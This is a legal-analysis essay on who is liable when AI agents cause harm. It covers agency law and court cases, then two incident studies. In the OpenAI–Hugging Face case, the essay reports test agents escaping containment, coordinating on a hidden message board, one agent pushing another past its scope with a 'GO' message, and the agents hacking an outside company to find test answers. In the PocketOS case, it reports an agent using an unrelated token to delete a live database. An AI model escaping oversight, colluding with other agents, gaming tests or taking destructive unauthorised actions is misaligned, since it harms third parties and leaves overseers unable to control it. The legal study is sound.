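The Lords assumed that only one of the companies could be liable. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), the English Court of Appeal dropped that assumption. A fitter's mate supplied by one subcontractor to another crawled through ducting in a factory roof and broke part of the sprinkler system, which flooded the factory. Each subcontractor had a man supervising the work who could have stopped him. The court held both companies vicariously liable and made them share the damages equally. Lord Justice May relied on both companies' right to control the worker. Lord Justice Rix preferred to ask whether the worker was so much a part of both businesses that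 both should answer for him.

By analogy with the crane case, the provider of a hosted model would remain responsible for it, because the deployer tells the model what to do but the provider's training largely determines how the model does it. A clause in the provider's terms of service that made the customer responsible for everything would not bind the owner of the burnt stand. The international rule on lent state organs suggested the opposite result.

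However, deployers also write lengthy standing instructions for how a model should work. The stevedores could not instruct the crane driver in this way. *Viasystems* therefore fits better, since the provider and the deployer both shape the work and can both stop it. On Lord Justice Rix's test, the maker would clearly be liable for the booking, because shipping its instruments is part of its business. The provider's liability is more doubtful, because it sells access to a model and may not know that anyone is using it to book freight.

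### Software as an instrument

The Restatement addresses computer programs and rules out all of these comparisons. Under its rules, only a person can be a principal or an agent, and a person means a human being, an organisation with legal capacity or a public body. A comment on this rule describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" and adds that a malfunction has the same legal consequences for the user as that of any other instrument, even if neither the designer nor the user anticipated it.

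Kolt argues that older descriptions of AI agents as machines that simply follow their programming are no longer accurate. The Restatement contrasts human agents with an automaton that "mindlessly but perfectly executes commands", and current AI agents don't match that description either, because they have to interpret vague instructions much as people do. But the Restatement's comment on programs is based on legal capacity and expressly covers behaviour that nobody expected, so being less predictable doesn't make a program a person.

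*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known decision of this kind. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares and was told that the discount could be claimed after travelling. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow this. Air Canada denied responsibility for the chatbot's answer. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, interpreted this as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and therefore owed Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars for negligent misrepresentation.

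In *AI and Liability*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) cites the case and argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, because companies would otherwise have a reason to replace staff with software that absolves them of blame. This is a good argument about incentives, but the tribunal did not need it, because it treated the chatbot as part of a website and found that the airline itself had been careless. Yao notes that California's AB 316 has since barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading the system's autonomy as a complete defence.

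The Munich regional court went further than the Canadian tribunal in a judgment of 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026). Two related publishing companies complained that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with its search results, linked them to scams and subscription traps. They said Google's system had mixed in information about other companies. Google replied that it was only displaying third parties' information and so, like an ordinary search engine, was liable only once someone had pointed out an obvious violation.

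The Munich court held that the summaries in Google's AI Overviews were Google's own content. It prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to 250,000 euros for each violation. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the court's main reasons were that the summaries use their own wording, that some of their claims appear in none of the sources, and that victims would otherwise have no remedy. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) adds that Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms. The court also refused to make users responsible for checking the facts, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

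The ruling may be overturned, since Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026) reports that Google intends to appeal. But Vetrugno lists decisions in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that support the same conclusion on other legal grounds, and the Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The publishers also had less to prove than someone seeking compensation would, because German law grants this kind of injunction without proof of fault.

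Google built the system, ran it and published the results, so the Munich court could attribute the summaries to Google without sorting out a chain of companies. Where several companies share an instrument, as in the crate example, one way to choose between them under the Munich reasoning is to ask which one presented the output as its own. That test points to the maker, because the booking went out in the maker's name.

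### Does agency law fit AI agents?

Most scholars who find agency law useful still don't apply it directly to software. Kolt uses it to identify problems, such as agents that know more than their principals or have to interpret vague instructions. He warns that applying it naively would reward operators for not controlling their AI agents. He would instead allocate liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it.

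He also sees a problem with the standard of care. The Restatement sets a higher standard for agents with special skills. If specialised AI agents had to meet it, wealthy developers might avoid building them and leave the work to companies with less money, whose products could be less safe.

Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a specification of harms that software engineering should help avoid. The law has to discipline a human agent with incentives and penalties, but a program can be denied access. An agent usually acts through application programming interfaces (APIs), which programs use to send each other requests, and whoever runs an API decides which requests it accepts. A carrier could, for instance, have its booking API reject any shipment without a dangerous-goods declaration. That might have prevented the fire more reliably than a duty of care. Desai and Riedl also find that computer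 science has neglected loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they want developers to train agents to handle both. Courts would still have to decide who pays when these measures fail to prevent harm.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks AI agents largely resemble traditional products and that tort law needs refinement rather than an overhaul. It can be hard to prove that an AI system caused a loss, but courts face similar uncertainty in medical malpractice cases, where nobody can be sure that proper treatment would have cured the patient. Herbosch would classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This helps a claimant suing a developer much more than one suing the instrument maker, which did not develop the model and may only have set it up badly.

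Yao keeps more of agency law but applies it to individual steps in an interaction. Courts would use the log to determine whether a human set a goal, whether a chain of subgoals or tool calls connects that goal to the harmful step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation. If the agent chose a harmful means to the user's goal, Yao compares it to an independent contractor. Liability would tend to fall on the developer or deployer that gave the agent so much discretion, unless the user had controlled or approved the means. If the agent pursued a different goal, Yao calls this a computational frolic and would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

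The missing battery would fall under the contractor rule, since the booking was a means of getting the crate to the fair. The maker would be liable as the deployer if it had set up the system itself. If it had bought a finished product from a vendor, it could argue that it was a user who had specified only the result.

This argument is weak, because employment status depends on the right to control the work, whether or not anyone uses that right. A company that can rewrite an agent's instructions, remove its tools and stop it at any moment has more control than a client has over a contractor. A contractor also has its own business and perhaps insurance. Yao reduces the problem by allowing courts to assign part of the fault to users who knowingly grant blanket authority, and to draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging if records are missing, but a user who types a one-line goal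 would still be better off than one who gives careful instructions.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, reject the analogy with human agents. Agency law assumes an agent who is loyal to a principal, but the user shares influence over a model's behaviour with the companies that train, host and adapt it, and cannot see most of what those companies do. They cite a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. They also cite AI agents that disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than their owner made an urgent-sounding request. They don't think scope of employment can be applied to AI either, because courts look for things like fatigue, drink and personal motives, which software doesn't have.

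Divided loyalty is a good reason not to trust an AI agent as one would trust a lawyer. It matters much less to the other exhibitor, who never relied on anyone's loyalty. Loyalty protects principals, but outsiders are protected by vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for harm caused by an employee's careless driving even if the employee is disloyal.

The objection about scope is stronger, at least against a test based on motives. An AI agent has no private life in which to go on a frolic, so either everything it does is within scope or the test has no meaning. *Bushey* suggests a better test: whether the harm was a characteristic risk of the business. When a business uses subagents, one such risk is that a detail gets lost as a task passes from one agent to another.

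### Can software commit a wrong?

The UK taskforce raised a more basic difficulty, which is that software owes no duties and so commits no wrong for which its user could be held liable. For this reason the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, calls the agency relationship "actively unhelpful" for AI systems that operate beyond their users' direction.

One possible answer is to attribute the agent's acts, rather than its liability, to the principal, and then ask whether those acts would have been wrongful if the principal had done them. English judges once showed some support for this idea. In *Broom v Morgan* (1953), a pub manager left a trapdoor open and his wife, who also worked there, fell through it. Spouses could not then sue each other for such injuries, but the Court of Appeal still held their employer liable. Lord Justice Denning reasoned that the liability was the employer's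 own. The House of Lords later preferred the view that an employer answers for the employee's wrong. Even the reasoning in *Broom* may not extend to software, because the husband did owe his wife a duty of care, although she couldn't sue him for breaching it.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two American law professors whose work Kolt discusses, would judge AI agents by objective standards, regardless of what the system intended. They argue that people should not get a reduced duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. A court following this approach would compare the agent with a reasonably careful human clerk. A clerk who had heard about the battery would surely have included it in the booking, so the maker would have to pay.

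Cheong and colleagues object that AI agents have no professional baseline, since benchmarks rank models without defining acceptable conduct. This is a problem for jobs that no human does, such as coordinating a thousand agents at once, but not for shipping a lithium battery, which people already do.

Legal personality for AI would also supply a wrongdoer, but it would have no money unless the law required it to hold assets or insurance. *Law-Following AI 4* (Cullen, 2022) instead proposes requiring AI systems to follow the law themselves. Vicarious liability alone constrains an AI agent less than a human, who can also be sued personally. Cullen also thinks a direct requirement is simpler, because a system that can estimate its principal's liability must already be able to reason about whether an act is illegal. This requirement might prevent some harm, but it would not compensate the victims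 of systems that fail to comply.

The remaining option is to sue the company for its own negligence instead of relying on vicarious liability, as the UK taskforce recommends. The harm must then be foreseeable, and Kolt doubts that this requirement suits systems whose behaviour is so hard to predict. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, are less worried because the law requires the defendant to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it comes about. Published incidents have already shown AI agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions, so a deployer can no longer claim that such behaviour was unforeseeable.

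Negligence is the safest route for a claimant under existing law, but the claim would fail if the maker was careful and the subagent still left out the battery. The maker would have had to pay if a human clerk had made the same mistake. Ayres and Balkin's approach would close this gap and remove a reason to replace clerks with software, but courts would have to accept that conduct can be careless even when no person was careless.

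### Permission to start subagents

A company that uses an orchestrator may never have considered whether the orchestrator should be able to start other agents. Blycha and colleagues count an agent created by another AI agent as an AI agent, even if it is a copy of its creator. They distinguish technical authorisation from legal authority. A system's records may show that an agent had permission to act without establishing who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. Blycha and colleagues propose registering each agent to an identified person or company and attaching legal limits that software checks as the agent acts. They consider it an open question whether the person responsible for an orchestrator should be strictly liable for its whole swarm.

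The consent rule for legal subagents is a good starting point. A deployer that chooses a product knowing that it divides work among subagents has shown consent to them, and that consent should cover a subagent whose task is part of the job the deployer set. The manager asked for the crate to reach the fair, so the consent covers the freight subagent, but it would not cover a subagent that the orchestrator started to renegotiate the maker's insurance.

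It is harder to say what access the deployer has consented to. Subagents inherit the parent's tools by default in Anthropic's kit and in a set of instructions in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation among agents. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) finds that research on delegation has focused on when and to whom agents should delegate, and has largely left open what resources the subagents should have. If a subagent can use the maker's payment account only because of a default setting, that access is weak evidence that anyone at the maker agreed to let it spend money.

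Engineers could make consent much easier to prove. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes limiting each subagent's access to what its task requires, as Tomašev and colleagues do, and also giving each subagent its own identity. The system in *L3M* (2026) refuses any request that would give a subagent wider access than its parent has. It also makes the right to start subagents a separate permission with three settings: the parent agent may start none, only subagents that end with the call that started them, or subagents that persist. A court could treat the deployer's choice of setting as evidence of whether it consented to subagents.

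The emergency exception should be narrow for software. It applies only when the agent cannot reach the principal, and an orchestrator can usually send a message and wait. The agent that agreed to the Davos sponsorship overnight could have waited until Heyneman woke up.

A subagent's lack of authority should also matter less when it injures a stranger than when it makes a contract. If the maker had forbidden subagents and the orchestrator started one anyway, the maker might not be bound by a contract the subagent made, unless the maker had led the other side to believe the subagent had authority. But the ban should not excuse the maker from liability for the fire. The subagent was still part of the maker's system, and the maker may have been careless in leaving the orchestrator able to start one. If the ban were enough, a company could write "do not delegate" in a prompt, leave the function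 switched on and avoid liability for whatever the subagents did.

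## Many agents inside one company: the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents run by OpenAI left the closed environment where the company was testing them and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was both the model provider and the deployer. Because it trained the models, set the tasks, chose the safeguards and ran the test environment, responsibility does not have to be divided between a supplier and a customer. The dispute is over whether a company is liable for harm that it did not order and, by its own account, did not know about at the time.

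### The task and the missing safeguards

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find weaknesses in software and exploit them. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI removed protections that its customers' versions have. According to its technical report of August 2026, it ran the test without the filters that block high-risk hacking, its usual standing instructions or the second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI also did not run its software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour on these tests, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It estimates that the version of this software it had by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though that version may be better than the one it had in July.

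The test made trouble more likely. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some may have been impossible. OpenAI had trained the main model to persist and to work with other agents, and its agents rarely gave up. Instead, they looked for the answers elsewhere and inferred that Hugging Face might have them.

OpenAI had given these agents separate tasks and meant them to work alone, rather than as subagents of one orchestrator. They found one another by leaving notes in a shared piece of internal software, which became a message board where they divided up the work. OpenAI's later account describes a loose collective whose members sometimes gave each other instructions. It describes no top-level agent, although one question Fortune (2026) reported soon after the break-in was whether the top-level agent had known what its subagents were doing. In one exchange, an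 agent paused because its task did not cover attacking Hugging Face. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as though it had received permission. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

### Warnings from May onwards

An agent left the first note on 12 May, during training. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team noticed both this access and the message board.

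On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board and probing OpenAI's research network. The on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the shared software crashed, OpenAI discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. The company took the software offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and told the manufacturer about one of them. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents were back on the internet with a new message board.

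OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Both accounts can be true, since one team can miss what another has seen.

Most of what the public knows about May and June comes from OpenAI. It asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that the request covered only 7 to 13 July.

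### Where the accounts differ

Figures for the number of agents come mainly from those suing OpenAI. The opening pages of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* refer to "hundreds". Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the filing puts the number at about 700, and an earlier private suit uses the same figure. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) includes a figure of about 17,600, which is the number of actions investigators recovered, not the number of agents.

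California says the attack lasted roughly two and a half days, which fits OpenAI's dates for the break-in, 11 to 13 July. The period is about five days if counted from 8 July, when the agents got back onto the internet, and two months if counted from the first note. The shortest period is the right one for the attack on Hugging Face, but the two-month period matters more to a claim that OpenAI was careless.

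OpenAI changed its description of the models. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which sounded like a coming product. A week later, it said the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. In its August report, OpenAI added that the prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and drove most of the attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol agents played a smaller part. Agents using another internal model broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, but OpenAI does not connect that model with the attack on Hugging Face.

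The accounts also differ on how OpenAI found out. The July statement says that its security team discovered the activity internally. California says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. The August report gives a more complicated sequence:

- Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in, without knowing whose it was.
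- OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.
- On 19 July an alert showed OpenAI that something was wrong on its own network.
- On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which confirmed that the details matched its own investigation.

OpenAI noticed the misbehaviour on its own but needed Hugging Face's help to learn whom its agents had attacked. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

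The damage seems to have been limited. According to Xinhua, Hugging Face's investigation found that the agents accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

### Two lawsuits in San Francisco

On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit legal group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer-crime statute, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses someone else's computer or causes such access. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the complaint's central claim: "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents."

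The computer-crime statute lets Hugging Face sue as the owner of the computers, but it has not done so. LASST therefore relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge a business practice that breaks another law. The plaintiff must have suffered a loss of its own, and LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can lose money or property by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission. OpenAI may still reply that LASST chose to give those briefings.

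LASST asks for an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through AI agents. It does not seek damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the state's own suit in the same court on 16 November. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that the suit appears to be the first by an American state over the incident. The state also uses the Unfair Competition Law, but adds a claim of public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights a community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI endangers the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. The state also says the company misled people about its precautions.

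California wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits from them and pay up to $2,500 for each violation. In its complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the state says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The number matters because a nuisance claim is about a continuing danger, and one accident would be weak evidence of that.

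OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The first claim could hurt OpenAI in a negligence case, because it is hard to argue that a problem the whole industry has identified was unforeseeable.

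Both suits are at an early stage, so anything in the complaints beyond what OpenAI has admitted is still only an allegation. The suits also rest on different ideas of responsibility. LASST needs the court to treat the agents' access as OpenAI's access. The state sometimes describes the break-in as OpenAI's own act, calling it "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", but its nuisance claim mainly concerns how people at OpenAI ran their tests. A court could accept that claim without deciding whose act the break-in was.

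### What section 1714.46 does

LASST expects OpenAI to argue that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. Against that argument, LASST relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, enacted as AB 316 and in effect since 1 January 2026. Under that section, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot defend themselves by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI developed and used these models, so it is hard to see how it could fall outside that description.

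The section is narrower than LASST's use of it might suggest. It removes one defense, but a defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was partly at fault. The section also does not create a new ground for suing, so a plaintiff must still prove whatever the claim requires, such as negligence or knowledge.

OpenAI cannot argue that it isn't liable because the agents acted on their own, but it can probably argue that nobody could have predicted what they would do. The two arguments may sound much alike in practice, so a judge would have to make sure that the second is about what OpenAI's staff had reason to expect and doesn't just restate the first. The warnings in May and June make the second argument much harder for OpenAI than for a company that had no such warnings.

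The section's reference to harm "to the plaintiff" raises another difficulty. Hugging Face would easily fit that wording, but LASST's harm is the time its staff spent after the event, and the state is suing on behalf of the public. OpenAI could argue that the section does not cover one or both of these suits. If it succeeded, neither suit would be defeated, but OpenAI could then raise an argument that LASST hoped to exclude.

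### The Federal Trade Commission's position

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, took a similar position in September. According to *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026), he warned that accountability for "rogue" AI lies with the humans who operate it, not with the tools, which is the instrument view. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) also describes him as refusing to treat AI agents as independent actors.

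Two years earlier, Ferguson had opposed an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC* that Ferguson argued the agency was stretching its powers by punishing a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool. The two positions are consistent because Rytr's customers would have posted the fake reviews, whereas no customer was using OpenAI's test agents.

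By 1 October the FTC had opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026), citing CNBC. Ferguson's warning indicates how the agency may use its powers, but it does not bind a California court. It also leaves open what the agency would have to prove against a company whose staff did not know what its agents were doing.

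### No order to attack: effective control

Nobody has produced an order to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI describes the agents' conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed". If the operation being tested is the break-in itself, the effective control test is not met.

If the operation is the ExploitGym test, the answer could change. OpenAI started the test, chose its goal and told the agents to use advanced hacking techniques, though not against real companies. The commentary on Article 8 would then make OpenAI responsible even for agents that ignored its limits, provided it really controlled the operation. But its control was poor once the agents could communicate and use the internet without its knowledge.

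The single delegated task works badly as the unit here, although it seemed natural for the lost battery warning in the crate example. Some agents were still looking for the answers to their own tasks, but others had dropped those tasks to help the collective. One agent wrote in its reasoning that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". A court using this unit might attribute the first group's acts to OpenAI but not the second group's. Sorting 700 agents this way would make little sense, since OpenAI had started them all and they were attacking the same victim.

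It would be better to treat the agents as OpenAI's organs, which would make OpenAI responsible for their acts even though they disobeyed. OpenAI supplied their models, instructions and computing power, and they could not continue without that computing power. OpenAI plainly was not exercising control over them, but that matters less for a group with no independent existence. The group had no members, money or machines except those it obtained from OpenAI or took from others while OpenAI's test was running.

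### Equipment and a common task: overall control

The Yugoslavia tribunal's test looks much easier to satisfy. OpenAI equipped the agents, gave them the same kind of task and organised the programme in which they worked. The test does not require OpenAI to have chosen Hugging Face as a target.

However, overall control requires an organised group, and OpenAI had not organised this one and had tried to keep the agents apart. The agents set up the message board, divided the work and developed their own rules for communicating. Even then they were only loosely organised: one agent complained that others had ignored its requests to pause, and some agents read the board and left. The *Tadić* test is based on the assumption that a group's members follow its leaders, and this group had no stable leadership for OpenAI to influence.

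OpenAI's training does provide some connection. The company had trained the main model to collaborate, and it believes this training carried over to settings where collaboration was forbidden. An army that teaches soldiers to work in teams has, in a weak sense, helped to organise the teams they later form. But teaching agents to collaborate in general falls short of coordinating or planning what this group did. OpenAI therefore had overall control if the group is all the agents taking its hacking tests, but probably not if the group is the collective that attacked Hugging Face.

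### Inside or outside the job

Suppose the agents had been human employees. A security company gives its trainees hacking exercises on a practice network, and several of them break into another firm to steal the answers. The company has forbidden this, but a ban doesn't by itself take an act outside the scope of employment, and the trainees are trying to finish their assigned work.

The evidence mostly supports this comparison. OpenAI's July statement described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write its technical report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI can reply that cheating defeated the purpose of the test, which was to measure what the models could do by themselves. Some agents also kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding what they needed, because they wrongly believed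 that the grading software would demand more. The extra attacks did not raise their scores. But an employee who misunderstands what the employer wants is still trying to do the job.

The conduct of the agents that abandoned their own tasks is closer to a frolic. Yao's distinction between pursuing the assigned goal by harmful means and pursuing a different goal matters where the developer and the deployer are different companies. OpenAI was both, so it would tend to be liable either way.

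*Bushey*, in which a drunken sailor damaged a dry dock, gives the clearest result because its test does not depend on motive. A business that trains agents to hack, tells them to hack and removes the usual safeguards runs a characteristic risk that they will hack the wrong target. On that reasoning, the break-in was within the scope of the work. The "GO" message does not change this, because one of OpenAI's agents could not give another authority to attack Hugging Face merely by claiming to have it.

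All of this still requires a court to treat software like an employee, which English law doesn't allow, according to the UK taskforce. On the instrument view, the break-in is OpenAI's own act, which avoids that problem but doesn't settle what OpenAI knew.

### The power to stop the agents

Command responsibility applies to individuals charged with international crimes, so it is only a comparison here. But it depends on whether the superior could have stopped the crimes and had reason to know of them, and those two criteria fit the facts better than the tests for attributing conduct to a state.

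OpenAI could stop the agents. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running, and by 23 July it had shut down all work using the family of models behind the attack. Nothing suggests it was unable to do the same on 27 June, when the on-call staff decided to let the run continue. The agents had escaped the limits on what they could reach, but OpenAI could still end their processes. That power was not completely safe, since agents gained administrator access to an internal computing cluster on 19 July.

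It is harder to say whether OpenAI had reason to know. By 5 July its staff had seen agents communicate without permission, reach the internet and compromise internal software, but had not seen them attack an outside company. A commander who learns that soldiers are leaving the barracks at night with their weapons has reason to investigate before anyone in the nearby town is hurt. OpenAI did investigate, but it then repaired the agents' containment and let them continue two days later.

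The comparison also shows a weakness in judging a company as one commander. One team noticed the message board in May, and a different team handled the July outage. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate concerns, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests these matters were not clear enough before.

### Whose knowledge counts as "knowingly"?

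The computer-crime statute requires access that is both knowing and without permission. LASST can easily show that Hugging Face had not agreed to the intrusion. Showing that the access was knowing is harder, because LASST must find someone whose knowledge counts as OpenAI's.

According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint cites METR's finding that some agents' reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". If a human employee had written that while breaking into Hugging Face, a court might well treat the employee's knowledge as the employer's, because American agency law often does this with facts that matter to an agent's duties. But under the Restatement, a program cannot be an agent, so this rule would not treat what a program writes as its owner's knowledge.

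If LASST treats the agents as instruments, it can more easily argue that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers, but the agents' written reasoning is then just output that nobody at the company had read. That reasoning would be more useful for proving OpenAI's knowledge if the agents were treated as employees, but current law does not recognise them as such. Section 1714.46 stops OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as a defence, but LASST must still prove knowledge as part of its case.

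The other possibility is to rely on what people at OpenAI knew. Different employees had noticed different signs, and courts have sometimes combined such knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to treat the combined knowledge of the bank's employees as the bank's own. That decision does not bind a California state court, and other courts have been wary of the idea.

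Even the combined knowledge may be too little. It shows that OpenAI knew its agents were escaping their restrictions, but not that OpenAI knew before 20 July that they were inside Hugging Face. LASST could argue that knowing about the escapes is enough, because a company knowingly causes any access that follows if it keeps running agents it knows are escaping. This argument stretches "knowingly" towards recklessness. It would be much stronger if emails or messages showed that someone had seen the agents enter another company's systems and let them continue. Agents had used Hugging Face accounts without permission in May, so when staff first noticed this could matter a great deal.

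The word "knowingly" also limits what LASST would gain by winning. An order not to "knowingly" access computers would not clearly cover another attack that nobody at OpenAI noticed. OpenAI might even be less likely to violate such an order if it monitored its agents less closely, although deliberately ignoring warnings could itself count as knowledge.

Zweifel-Keegan argues that consumer-protection law covers the acts of autonomous agents but that criminal hacking law may not. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports similar doubts among experts about whether American law covers rogue agents. A bipartisan group of senators wants to change this and proposes civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A knowledge requirement makes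 sense when the penalty is prison, but less sense for deciding who pays to repair a company's servers.

### What a negligence claim would add

For a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused Hugging Face's loss, and that harm of this kind was foreseeable. It would not have to show that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack, or that the exact route or target was foreseeable.

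Removing safeguards for the test was not necessarily careless. A company that wants to know how well a model can hack must let it try, and many people would criticise OpenAI if it released a model without finding out. But the fewer restrictions the model has, the more the company depends on containment. By 5 July OpenAI knew that its containment had failed. A claimant would probably first attack the decision to resume the tests two days later without the monitoring software OpenAI already used elsewhere. A court might also ask why staff let the June run continue.

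It is harder to show that OpenAI's earlier failures caused the attack. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found in early July, but the agents then got out through a different one that nobody had known about, so a slightly better repair might have made no difference. Monitoring or a longer pause would probably have helped whichever weakness the agents used. The earlier failures may also have contributed to the attack directly. The main model was in training while agents had the message board and internet access, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating and unauthorised communication. By ignoring the signs in May, OpenAI lost a chance to prevent the attack and may also have given the model more practice at both.

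OpenAI could also argue that others share the blame. The manufacturer of the internal software had sold a product with unknown flaws, Hugging Face's own systems had weaknesses, and some of its users had left their credentials exposed on the internet. Section 1714.46 allows such arguments. They might reduce what OpenAI owes but are unlikely to excuse it completely, because its own agents exploited all of those weaknesses.

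Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, has shown little interest in suing. It reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that after OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to a programme that provides its models to cyber defenders. Delangue's remark would not weaken a negligence claim, because negligence does not require malice. But a liability rule that depends on the victim suing does little when the victim and the company responsible would rather work together.

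## Another company's model inside a customer's systems: the PocketOS database deletion

OpenAI trained, instructed and ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but at PocketOS four companies each controlled a different part of the system that failed. PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for rental businesses, mostly car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026, Anysphere's AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production (live) database those businesses relied on. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database.

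### The deletion and the recovery

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate testing environment, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. To do so, it looked for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says nobody there knew it could also delete data. Railway's interface required no confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups Railway kept in the same volume.

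PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy of the database. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway then recovered all the data, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's post on the company's blog. Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters, even if a customer hasn't set up backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane announcing the recovery on 27 April, and adds that the publication had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. The public account of the agent's behaviour therefore comes mostly from Crane, who had already contacted lawyers.

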